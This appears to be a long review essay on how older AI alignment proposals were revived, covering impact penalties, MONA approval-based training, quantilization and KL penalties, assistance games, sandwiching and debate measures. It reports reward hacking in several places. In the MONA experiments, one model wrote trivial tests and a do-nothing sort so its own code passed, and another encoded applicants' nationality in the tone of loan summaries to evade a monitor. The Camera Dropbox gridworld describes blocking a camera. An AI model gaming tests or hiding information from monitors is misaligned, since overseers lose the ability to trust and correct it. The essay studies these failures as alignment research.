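The new penalty is closer to a panel of reviewers with an adjustable veto than to a measure of impact. The old penalty's main attraction was that it required no opinion about what counts as harm, because random goals were enough. The new one is only as good as the overseers' opinions. It also still counts differences in both directions, so it penalises an action the overseers consider much safer than the default as heavily as one they consider much more dangerous. This matters little if the default is the safest choice.

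### Results in text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which the player can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting someone. At each step the player chooses from about five actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how much each action would help the player win. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, served as overseers, each responsible for one concern, such as honesty or physical and emotional harm. The default was the action with the fewest violations. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each game.

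| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates stayed within about three percentage points of every target. With the 15% target, violations fell by about two fifths in the first game, with no loss of reward. In the second game, they fell by three fifths, and reward fell by about a fifth.

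It is less clear how much the overseers contributed. A cruder system could ignore them and switch at random between the default and the most useful action. With the same violation rates as the actual system had at the 10% target, it would earn about 45 in the first game and 301 in the second, assuming reward rises in proportion to violations. The actual rewards were higher, at 49 and 332, but by less than the usual variation between runs.

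A separate call to Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations for each action, and the system used these counts to choose the default and adjust the weight. A developer with a detector that good could simply forbid the actions it flags. The method would be more useful where violations can be detected only after the action, but then someone would have to choose a safe default without the detector's help.

Overman and Bayati also compared their method with the original penalty in a gridworld, where an agent must cross a field without harming the animals in it. The number of animals rises and falls with the seasons. Both methods used true Q-values, but only theirs adjusted its weight. At nearly equal violation rates (about 23%), their method earned a reward of 70 and the original earned 62. Adjusting the weight therefore seems to help even without language models, at least when the danger changes over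 time.

### From approval to a training rule

Christiano's 2014 proposal, set out in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, describes how an agent should use its overseer's ratings to choose actions, but not how to train the agent. He expected developers to start with simple agents and simple overseers and strengthen both together.

Eleven years later, Sebastian Farquhar and six colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method in *MONA*, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in what each action earns:

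- In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors the action with the highest reward now plus expected rewards at all later steps.
- In MONA, training favors the action with the highest reward now plus the overseer's approval, which is a forecast of how useful the action will be later.

The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can foresee those benefits.

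MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward for behavior the designers did not want, and a multi-step hack needs at least two actions, none of which is enough alone. Suppose a model writes tests for a program and earns a score for their quality, then writes the program and earns a second score equal to the share of those tests it passes. Thorough tests earn 0.9, and the program then passes 60% of them, for a total of 1.5. Trivial tests earn 0.8, and the program passes them all, for a total of 1.8. Ordinary training reinforces the trivial tests because their total is higher. MONA trains the test-writing step on the quality score alone, so it reinforces the thorough tests.

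Farquhar and his co-authors also made this argument formally, using causal diagrams. An agent has an incentive to control something only if it lies on a path from the agent's action to its reward. In ordinary training these paths run through every later step, while in MONA they end at the current one. The agent still has an incentive to win the overseer's approval by deception, so MONA does not prevent single-step hacks such as flattery. Richard Ngo had also objected in 2020 that a model may learn to plan ahead even if its training is short-sighted. Farquhar's team accepted that their method removes a reason for long-term hacks but does not guarantee that a model will avoid them.

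An agent trained with MONA has the same drawback as Christiano's approval-directed chess player. It would probably never learn a move like the one the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. But it can do more than copy people. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position onward, the agent does at least as well as that expert.

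### Two language-model tasks and a gridworld

*MONA* reports two experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fairly small Google model, and one in a gridworld. In the first, the model wrote ten tests and then a program, much as in the example above. A second copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but not for coverage. The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer", because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

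After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was cheating openly. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured reward, but MONA produced better programs, judged by tests the model had not written. MONA did not directly reward thorough tests either, since the grader gave no credit for coverage. The MONA-trained model apparently kept writing varied tests because it had no incentive to stop.

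In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues arranged the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. Right decisions earned a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

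MONA scored about 0.4. Ordinary training scored higher, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The ordinarily trained model had learned to hide nationality in its tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it noted "a very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English teacher with the same figures, it warned that little money was left over. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not.

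These results support short-sighted training more than they support approval. In one loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results hardly changed.

Another variation shows that the kind of approval can matter a great deal. The researchers gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the decision, and used the result as approval instead of asking a model to rate the summary. The hack came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy. Approval therefore has to be based on whether a plan looks good. If it depends on what the plan achieves, the method becomes more like ordinary training.

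The gridworld, Camera Dropbox, adapts a toy problem from 2015. An agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The hack is to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. The fully short-sighted agent did not learn this, but agents that looked further ahead did. The approval was ideal because the researchers calculated it from an agent that already solved the task as intended.

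A fourth environment, in which two agents bid in auctions, gave no clear result. Ordinary training was supposed to teach the agents to collude, but it didn't, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on current systems because people can still mostly detect and fix those systems' hacks. They therefore intended the revival as an experiment rather than a practical method.

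### When the overseer has to learn

The follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), used only the gridworld. It took its final figures from data the DeepMind team had released for a neural-network version of the agent. Ordinary training produced the hack 91.5% of the time and the intended behavior 7.7% of the time. MONA produced no hacks and the intended behavior 99.9% of the time. Heath did not repeat these training runs in full, so the figures are not an independent replication.

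Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a signal closer to what a real overseer could provide. One simple classifier estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behavior, and another estimated how likely it was to belong to the hack. The difference between the two estimates served as approval. The best run again produced no hacking, but the agent showed the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time.

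As Heath acknowledges, the absence of hacking here means very little, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. A longer run might recover the intended behavior or bring the hack back. Still, the result shows that Christiano's idea lacks a learned overseer whose approval is good enough to train on.

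### Myopia by accident

In the same online discussion of abandoned ideas, one commenter argued that developers had already adopted short-sighted training without meaning to (and made a similar point about quantilization). Developers commonly train a chatbot by treating each reply as a separate episode with its own reward. The model therefore earns nothing for steering the user towards questions that are easier to answer well, or for making the user more dependent on it. The commenter thought the main reason was convenience, because in a long episode it is hard to tell which action earned the reward, but allowed that some developers may have done it on purpose and that the practice might be out of date.

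The comparison with MONA is reasonable for short answers, because people rating a reply often consider whether it will be useful later, which is a kind of approval. The comparison is much weaker for a coding agent, whose reply may be a whole project. The agent can write a misleading test early on and benefit from it before the episode ends. If its reward depends on the finished program, the rating also measures a result rather than predicting one. *MONA* recommends steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate. Developers are training models over longer horizons, as the paper notes, so any protection this accidental resemblance gave is probably shrinking.

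If the commenter is right, short-sighted training reached ordinary products years before the MONA experiments. But nobody had to revive Christiano's proposal to get there, so this is better described as a coincidence than as a practical revival.

### Which conditions held

The table applies the five candidate conditions to the two rebuilt methods.

| Condition | Overman and Bayati | *MONA* |
|---|---|---|
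| Language-model testbed | Yes, except in the gridworld | Yes, except in the gridworld |
| Judge who knows less than the model | Overseers were a smaller model | Partly: the loan monitor saw the summary but not the application, while the test grader saw everything and was as capable as the agent |
| Original author | None | None |
| New funding | No funder named | Google DeepMind staff, no outside funder named |
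| Earlier benchmark | MACHIAVELLI (2023), built for other purposes | None for this proposal |

Neither revival needed an original author. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli did not work on the new penalty, and Christiano neither co-wrote *MONA* nor appears in its acknowledgments. But DeepMind researchers had built on approval-directed agents in 2020 with a method called decoupled approval, and the first author of that work, Jonathan Uesato, discussed early ideas with Farquhar's team. The gap in work on approval-based training was therefore about five years, not eleven. Farquhar's team also had a model and a training system because it worked at a large company, though outsiders could probably have used a downloadable model, as Arnesen and colleagues did for debate.

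The cheating also did not require a grader that knew less than the agent. The test grader was a copy of the agent, and it failed to prevent cheating because its instructions did not mention coverage.

The case that cheap language models enabled the revivals is stronger, but it depends on the experiment. Somebody could have run the simplest version of Camera Dropbox in 2015, since it needs only a standard planning method and a very small board, but that version could not have shown that a model would hide a nationality in its tone. In the text games, five overseers each score about five actions at each of 100 steps, over ten runs, which gives about 25,000 scores for one target in one game. Three targets and two games require about 150,000 scores, more than people could reasonably supply.

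Benchmarks alone did not revive impact penalties. SafeLife already offered a way to measure side effects in 2020, but work on the proposal still declined.

The new penalty's rule for adjusting the weight is not among the five conditions. It comes from conformal decision theory, which other researchers presented at a robotics conference in 2024. The rule solved the old problem of choosing a weight, and it worked with the original Q-values in the seasonal gridworld. This part of the revival had to wait for the mathematics but did not require a language model.

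## Amplification, quantilization and assistance games: partial, unplanned and missing revivals

Debate, impact penalties and approval-based training are fairly clear revivals. Amplification, quantilization and assistance games are harder to classify, which makes them a useful check on the candidate conditions.

The online discussion that put impact measures first among abandoned ideas also listed quantilizers, assistance games, market making, STEM AI and microscope AI. In market making, one model predicts what a person will eventually believe, and another searches for arguments that would change the prediction. STEM AI would work only on scientific and technical problems and learn as little as possible about people. Microscope AI means studying a trained model's internals to find out what it has learned, without letting it act.

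Several commenters disputed the list. One said market making was no more abandoned than amplification or debate, since researchers had trouble getting any of these methods to work. Another expected developers to turn to microscope AI once a training run looked dangerous. A third thought assistance games were basically the right idea but agreed researchers had largely dropped them.

Counting papers doesn't settle the dispute. One catalogue of safety research in 2025 lists six papers on debate, five on assistance games and four on "mild optimisation", the family that includes quantilization. The counts are rough, because the compilers spent only about two hours on each topic and a reader found invented titles in one entry. Still, they show no large gap between debate and two supposedly abandoned ideas. What researchers did with each idea is more informative.

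### Amplification with and without the person

In 2021 a team that included Christiano and Leike trained GPT-3, a large OpenAI language model, to summarise whole novels. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could rate the work at each level without reading the book, because they had the summaries from the level below. About 5% of the final summaries were as good as human-written ones. In 2022 Leike and others at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would have missed. This is closer to recursive reward modelling, since a model helps a person rate another model's work.

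The book experiment kept the human supervisor but simplified how the task was split. A fixed procedure cut each book into passages, so nobody had to work out how to divide a difficult question, which had been the larger unknown in 2018. The experiment may have been a continuation rather than a revival, since it came only three years after the original papers and Ought had studied how people split questions in the meantime.

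Some people see a much larger revival in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. One commenter in another online discussion took OpenAI's o3 as evidence that Christiano's approach was broadly right, while admitting to not knowing the details of how o3 worked. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains the resemblance through AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017:

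1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win.
2. A search program consults the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, and so plays much better than the network alone.
3. The network learns to predict the results of the search, and the cycle repeats.

After 40 days, the program with search was rated 5,185, while the best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. The network alone was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. Search amplifies the network, and training then distils the improvement back into it.

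A language model might improve in the same way. It would reason at length, and its successor would learn to give the same final answers without writing out the reasoning. The successor would then reason at length itself. Forethought warns that this might not work, because progress could stop early or each round might need a larger model.

Training a reasoning model follows the same cycle as amplification, but the correction comes from a different source. In Go, the rules decide who has won. *DAPO* (2025), a published method for training reasoning models, gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and −1 otherwise. Christiano and his co-authors wanted amplification for tasks whose results nobody could check, so they relied on the person who splits the question. A reasoning model instead learns whatever chain of reasoning tends to end in a correct answer. Reasoning models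 may therefore implement amplification as a way to make models more capable, but they do not implement it as a method of supervision.

Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, proposed a way to restore some of the supervision. They think people cannot split very complex tasks into parts, so a reasoning model would do it. An AI system of roughly human ability, which developers would keep aligned with people's current values, would then solve and judge the parts.

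Mai and colleagues' plan assumes that if the parts are acceptable, the whole will be too. In their example, an assistant booking dinner for a group can safely ask each guest for preferences, look for a restaurant that suits everyone and book a table. But if it combines these steps badly, it books a table at every restaurant anybody likes and only then looks for one that suits them all. Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how the model may combine the parts, but they have not tested the plan. The plan also needs a program that can check whether the final solution is correct, so it does not cover the tasks for which amplification was most attractive.

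### The bound behind quantilization

A quantilizer samples an action from the top-ranked fraction q of a trusted distribution D, which gives each action's probability under a reasonably safe source, such as human demonstrations.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the property behind Taylor's bound on harm. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a. This cost is never negative and does not affect the ranking.

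- The probabilities in the top fraction add up to q under D. The quantilizer divides them by q so that they add up to 1, and gives every other action a probability of zero. No action's probability can therefore exceed D(a)/q.
- The expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost. It is therefore at most the sum of D(a)c(a)/q, or 1/q times the expected cost of drawing from D.

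Suppose one in a thousand trading plans that people propose would crash the market, at a cost of $1 billion. The average hidden cost of a plan is then $1 million. If the plans that cause crashes also look the most profitable, they all fall in the top tenth, where they make up one plan in a hundred. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then cost $10 million on average, while an agent that always took the most profitable-looking plan would cost $1 billion.

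The bound fails if the hidden effects can also be good. Suppose half of the actions people take have a hidden benefit of 100 points and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The average hidden effect is zero, but the top tenth of actions could all be harmful. The bound also weakens over repeated decisions, where MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. If each of three decisions can make an action ten times as likely, a harmful sequence of three can become a thousand times as likely.

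Carey tested quantilizers on three small control tasks and games, in which the agent had a mistaken objective and some human demonstrations. In a pinball game, for example, an agent could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, quantilizers did better than agents that maximised the mistaken objective. They clearly beat imitation in only one, where a simulated robot had to hop. In pinball, the only test to which the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

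These experiments needed no language model, but language models made a trusted distribution much easier to obtain. Carey and a volunteer had spent about four hours recording demonstrations for the hopping robot. A language model trained on human writing is already a distribution over things people might write. To quantilize with it, a researcher can generate a hundred answers, rank them and pick one of the ten best at random. This requires a very large number of samples when q is very small, and a comment in Forethought's newsletter describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

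Researchers already use a close relative of this method. Khan and colleagues generated 16 drafts of a debate speech and kept the most persuasive one. A speech had to appear among the drafts to be chosen, so this selection could make no speech more than 16 times as likely as it would be in a single draft. A quantilizer with q = 1/16 has the same limit, although Khan and colleagues used the method to get better debates.

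### The KL penalty

The commenter who said that developers had adopted short-sighted training by accident made a similar claim about quantilization. When developers train a language model on human ratings, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The commenter called this penalty a more elegant version of quantilization and said developers had adopted it only because the model's output became incoherent without it.

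Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the following reward for an answer y to a prompt x:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is a rating learned from human judgements, ρ is the original model, π is the model in training and β sets the weight of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With this reward, the ideal model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets this as updating a prior belief (the original model) on evidence (the ratings). The multiplier rises smoothly with the rating, whereas a quantilizer discards every answer below a cut-off.

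Both methods allow limited optimisation around a distribution that people trust. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of D makes each of those actions 1/q times as likely as it was under D. Its KL divergence from D is therefore log(1/q), or about 2.3 nats for the top tenth. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 8 nats. A quantilizer with that divergence would sample from about the top 1/3,000 of answers.

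But the KL penalty limits only the average change, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become. If a model gives a disastrous answer once in a billion times and training raises this to once in a hundred, the answer becomes ten million times as likely, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.15. A quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of answers has a much larger divergence, but it could make the disastrous answer at most ten times as likely.

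Training favors such a change if the answer's mistaken rating is high enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the original model while being no more useful.

Kwa and colleagues also analysed an agent that picks at random from answers above a certain reward, which amounts to quantilization. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed errors again remove any gain in usefulness. A quantilizer can therefore limit the harm from a bad rating, but it cannot make the rating informative. The two reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, so this may not be a serious problem for models like those.

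### Whether it was an accident

Ziegler and colleagues, who included Christiano, Irving and Amodei, gave several reasons for the penalty. It kept output varied and, in their writing tasks, coherent and on topic. It also kept the model from moving too far from the kind of text on which the learned rating was valid, which is similar to the reason for quantilizing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also mentions both language quality and reward model errors.

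The commenter was therefore right that the penalty did not come from quantilization, but wrong to call its adoption entirely accidental. Ziegler and colleagues took it from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers first applied such a penalty to dialogue agents well before large language models became popular. Developers seem to have reached an idea similar to quantilization independently, so this is better described as a parallel invention than as a practical revival.

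Both methods also have a weakness when the trusted distribution is a language model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a model only predicts what people would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor has to assign some probability to actions people would never take, because it cannot rule them out. Training can then make those actions more likely.

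Cohen and colleagues proved that, with an idealised predictor, an agent could wait for something unprecedented and then pursue nearly maximal reward while diverging only slightly from the predictor, as measured by KL divergence. More training data would reduce the problem extremely slowly. They also trained an open language model, Mixtral, and found a milder version of the problem. Quantilizers have a similar weakness, because their expected harm is bounded by 1/q times the expected harm of the predictor's actions, which may be much higher than that of people's actions.

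The commenter warned that developers might stop using the penalty or repeatedly switch to measuring it from a newer model. Both happened in work published in 2025. *DAPO* removed the penalty as "not necessary" for reasoning models, which can end up far from where they started. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists five other projects that left it out and two that kept it. One of the five, Skywork-OR1, found that the penalty held the model too close to its starting point and that the model's test scores stopped improving.

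*Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept the penalty but periodically replaced the original model with a recent copy of the trained one, which allowed more drift each time. Similarly, taking the top tenth of a distribution, then the top tenth of the result, and so on ten times, could make an action ten billion times as likely.

Dropping the penalty is easier to justify when a program checks answers against known solutions, since such a reward has fewer errors to exploit. But checkers can be wrong too, as the faulty programming tests in the debate experiments showed. The largest companies may do something different from these published projects.

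### Assistance games without language models

Researchers have recently done experimental and theoretical work on assistance games, but without using language models as assistants. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gave two reasons why researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complex tasks. The assistant has to plan while unsure of what the person wants, which takes an enormous amount of computation. It also needs an accurate model of how people behave, or it may work badly with real users. Earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals.

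Laidlaw and colleagues ran their own experiment in a building game based on Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. Only the person sees the plan of the house, but both the person and the assistant can place and break blocks. They share a reward of 1 for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one. With a standard training method, the assistant learned to do almost nothing, probably because most of the blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, and used a search similar to AlphaGo Zero's to choose the assistant's moves.

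When helping a simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the number of actions the person took from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3%. Real players rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. The new assistant also learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

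Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistance-game assistant with one trained on human ratings, because it is hard to rate a single move such as a step to the left. Their results therefore don't show that assistance games are better than training on human ratings, the method they are supposed to replace.

The theoretical work is newer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with many rounds. In each round, the person knows what they want and acts, and the assistant sees only the action before responding. The two have to develop a kind of code while trying to do well in every round.

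Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found the first efficient methods with a performance guarantee for this problem. Over time, the person and the assistant together earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No fast method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Halving the average shortfall from this level takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the person and the assistant agree on part of the code beforehand. The guarantee assumes that the person also follows a prescribed method, which real users would not do.

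It is doubtful whether either project counts as a revival. Laidlaw and colleagues cite smaller experiments from 2018, 2020 and 2024, so work on assistance games never really stopped. They also describe how to build a version in which the assistant is a language model, but nobody seems to have built it yet. A language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to the simulated user, and another model that knew the task would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions and less reason to make its work look better than it was.

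Although cheap language models could play all three roles, the idea did not return in this form, probably mainly because training on human ratings already produced useful assistants. Such training needs no simulated user and no planning over a whole conversation, because raters only have to compare replies.

Language models may also have made the original problem seem less urgent. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that models trained on human writing understand human values "fairly innately now". If that is right, an assistant still wouldn't know what a particular user wants today, but the old picture of a robot that knows nothing about people would be less accurate.

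A simulated user may also introduce new errors. The participant who thought assistance games were basically right also thought they were hard to make robust when the assistant's assumptions are wrong. An assistant trained with an unrealistic simulated user would have wrong assumptions about real users.

### The proposals compared

Assistance games met most of the candidate conditions for a revival. Cheap language models were available, and Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, worked on the Minecraft experiment. The team had grants from Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation, and it built a benchmark. Together, these conditions were not enough to produce a language-model version.

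Assistance games lacked one condition for revival, a judge who knows less than the model. In an assistance game, only the person knows the goal. This fits the idea that language models mainly helped proposals for supervising a more capable system, though one dormant proposal is weak evidence.

Funding was not enough to keep a proposal active either. *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes a funder who recommended a grant for Turner's work mainly because trusted colleagues were excited about it, but work on impact penalties later declined.

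The table compares the proposals, with debate split into experiments and theory. "Unknown" means the available evidence does not show whether the condition held.

| Proposal and later work | Language-model testbed | Judge knows less than the model | Original author involved | New funding | Earlier benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, experiments | Mostly, but people also served as debaters | Yes | Not in the main experiments of 2022–2024 | Unknown | Yes, a reading test built for other purposes |
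| Debate, theory | No | Assumed | Irving, on three of five papers | Unknown | No |
| Amplification and recursive reward modelling: book summaries and critiques | Yes | Yes for the books, partly for the critiques | Christiano and Leike | Unknown | Unknown |
| Approval-based training: *MONA* | Yes, except in the gridworld | Partly | No | No outside funder named | No |
| Impact penalties: Overman and Bayati | Yes, except in the gridworld | Yes, smaller models as overseers | No | No funder named | Yes, text games built for other purposes |
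| Quantilization: the KL penalty, a parallel invention | Yes, though the penalty is older | Not required | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Assistance games: Minecraft and theory | No | No, the person knows more about the goal | Russell on both, Dragan on one | Grants named for Minecraft, but unknown whether new | No, the team built its own |

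## Benchmarks and common measures: cause or result of revival

The last possible condition for revival is that somebody had recast the proposal as a benchmark. A benchmark was clearly not enough by itself, because SafeLife had not kept work on impact penalties going. Whether one was necessary depends partly on whether the benchmarks came before the revivals. Researchers offered several general ways of testing oversight methods between 2021 and 2025, but some of the revivals were already under way.

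### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, wanted alignment researchers to practise on existing models. Cotra (2021) observed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* that GPT-3 had learned enough from medical text to give better advice than strangers on an internet forum, but would not reliably do so. A user who knows less medicine than the model would struggle to tell whether it was giving the best advice it could.

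In sandwiching, researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The less capable group tries to get the model to produce work as good as the experts could get from it, without using the experts' knowledge. The experts then check how close they came. For example, people who cannot program might supervise a model that writes short functions, with software engineers as the experts.

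The less capable group could use debate, amplification or plain conversation, so researchers could in principle compare several old proposals on one task. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested that an easy way to form this group was to give capable people too little time or withhold some relevant facts from them. Debate researchers had been withholding facts from judges since the pixel game of 2018.

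*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first trial of sandwiching, a simplified version run at Anthropic in which an answer key replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers school, university and professional subjects. The other used QuALITY, with five minutes per question. Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter chatbot, which they could question in any way they liked, and then a different 100 without it.

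| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Several people alone, votes combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Several people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

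A person with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model's best result. Participants learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On the exam questions, they often asked the model whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation each time so that its earlier answers would not influence the next. On the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

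The figures leave out one person from each task who scored far above the others without help, with 84% on the exams and 89% on the stories. Bowman and his co-authors removed them because sandwiching needs people who know less than the model. Their removal probably doesn't explain the result, since including them would have raised the unaided averages only to about 63% and 57%.

A more serious weakness is that participants saw the correct answer after every question, which helped them learn which strategies worked. People supervising a more capable system would have no such feedback. Participants were also too confident. When their combined vote had the highest confidence on the scale, it was right 81% of the time on the exams and 88% on the stories.

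People now add much less to a model's accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgements improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the items. This method combines separate judgements and does not let people question the model, so its result is not directly comparable with the earlier one. But the two results suggest that a task may not stay suitable for sandwiching for long, because models soon catch up with the experts.

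Researchers can still find new tasks. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users with little knowledge of software development guide a model as it writes a requirements document for a program, and an expert evaluates the document.

### A score for honesty

Most debate experiments measured how often the judge was right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argued in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that this is the wrong measure, because a judge can score well without providing any oversight. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, so a judge that always believed it would be right just as often.

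Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that one in a separate run. The two need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is −0.22 + 0.51 = 0.29, so arguing for the true answer works slightly better. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the score is zero.

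In a debate where copies of one model speak at the same time, the judge hears both arguments in a single run, so the probabilities add up to 1. A judge who gives the true answer 0.8 gives the false one 0.2, and the score is −0.22 + 1.61 = 1.39. Here the new score contains the same information as the judge's accuracy. The two measures differ for consultancy, where accuracy depends on how often the adviser happens to defend the truth.

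Pallavi Sudhir and co-authors tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model, and some of the debaters had a calculator that the judge lacked. They reported the results using a variant of the score that avoids infinite values. It equals twice the difference between p(true) and p(false), so its maximum is 2.

| Set-up | Score | p(true) − p(false) |
|---|---|---|
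| Debate, four versions | 1.37–1.42 | 0.68–0.71 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28–0.37 | 0.14–0.18 |

Debate did best, but it was only modestly better than giving the judge no help. Consultancy did much worse than a single written argument, apparently because the adviser could mislead the judge further when answering questions. Comparing debate only with consultancy would therefore have made debate look far more useful than it was. Longer debates did no better than short ones. More persuasive debaters increased the advantage of arguing honestly, much as Khan and colleagues had found that they increased judge accuracy.

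The demonstration was small and used one judge. It relied on models that were told to lie, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might lie differently. The score is an average, so a method could do well and still let through a rare, disastrous lie.

### Debate as the gap widens

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. It measures general ability by chess-style Elo ratings from a website where people compare models' answers. A model rated 400 points above another should win about ten comparisons out of eleven.

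Each model then received separate ratings as a debater and as a judge. On questions about common misconceptions, models with greater general capability were better judges but no better at misleading a judge in a debate. Results were similar on two other question sets, while on a fourth neither rating changed much with capability.

From these trends, they estimated how well a chain of overseers would work, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. With a total gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate for debate was 51.7%, which Elasky and colleagues note was the highest among the four oversight games tested. But that is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never succeeds in the other games.

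The chance of success generally fell as the gap widened, and for debate it approached 50%. This projection is discouraging, but Engels and colleagues based it on straight lines fitted to the results of single debates and did not run the chain itself.

### Which came first

The table compares the dates of the measures with those of the renewed experiments.

| Proposal | Task or measure | Renewed experiments | Which came first |
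|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | QuALITY, 2021 | From 2022 | The task |
| Debate | GPQA, 2023, and agent score difference, 2025 | From 2022 | The experiments |
| Amplification and recursive reward modelling | Sandwiching, proposed in 2021 and tried in 2022 | Book summaries in 2021, critiques in 2022 | Neither clearly |
| Impact penalties | SafeLife, 2020, and MACHIAVELLI, 2023 | 2026 | The benchmarks |
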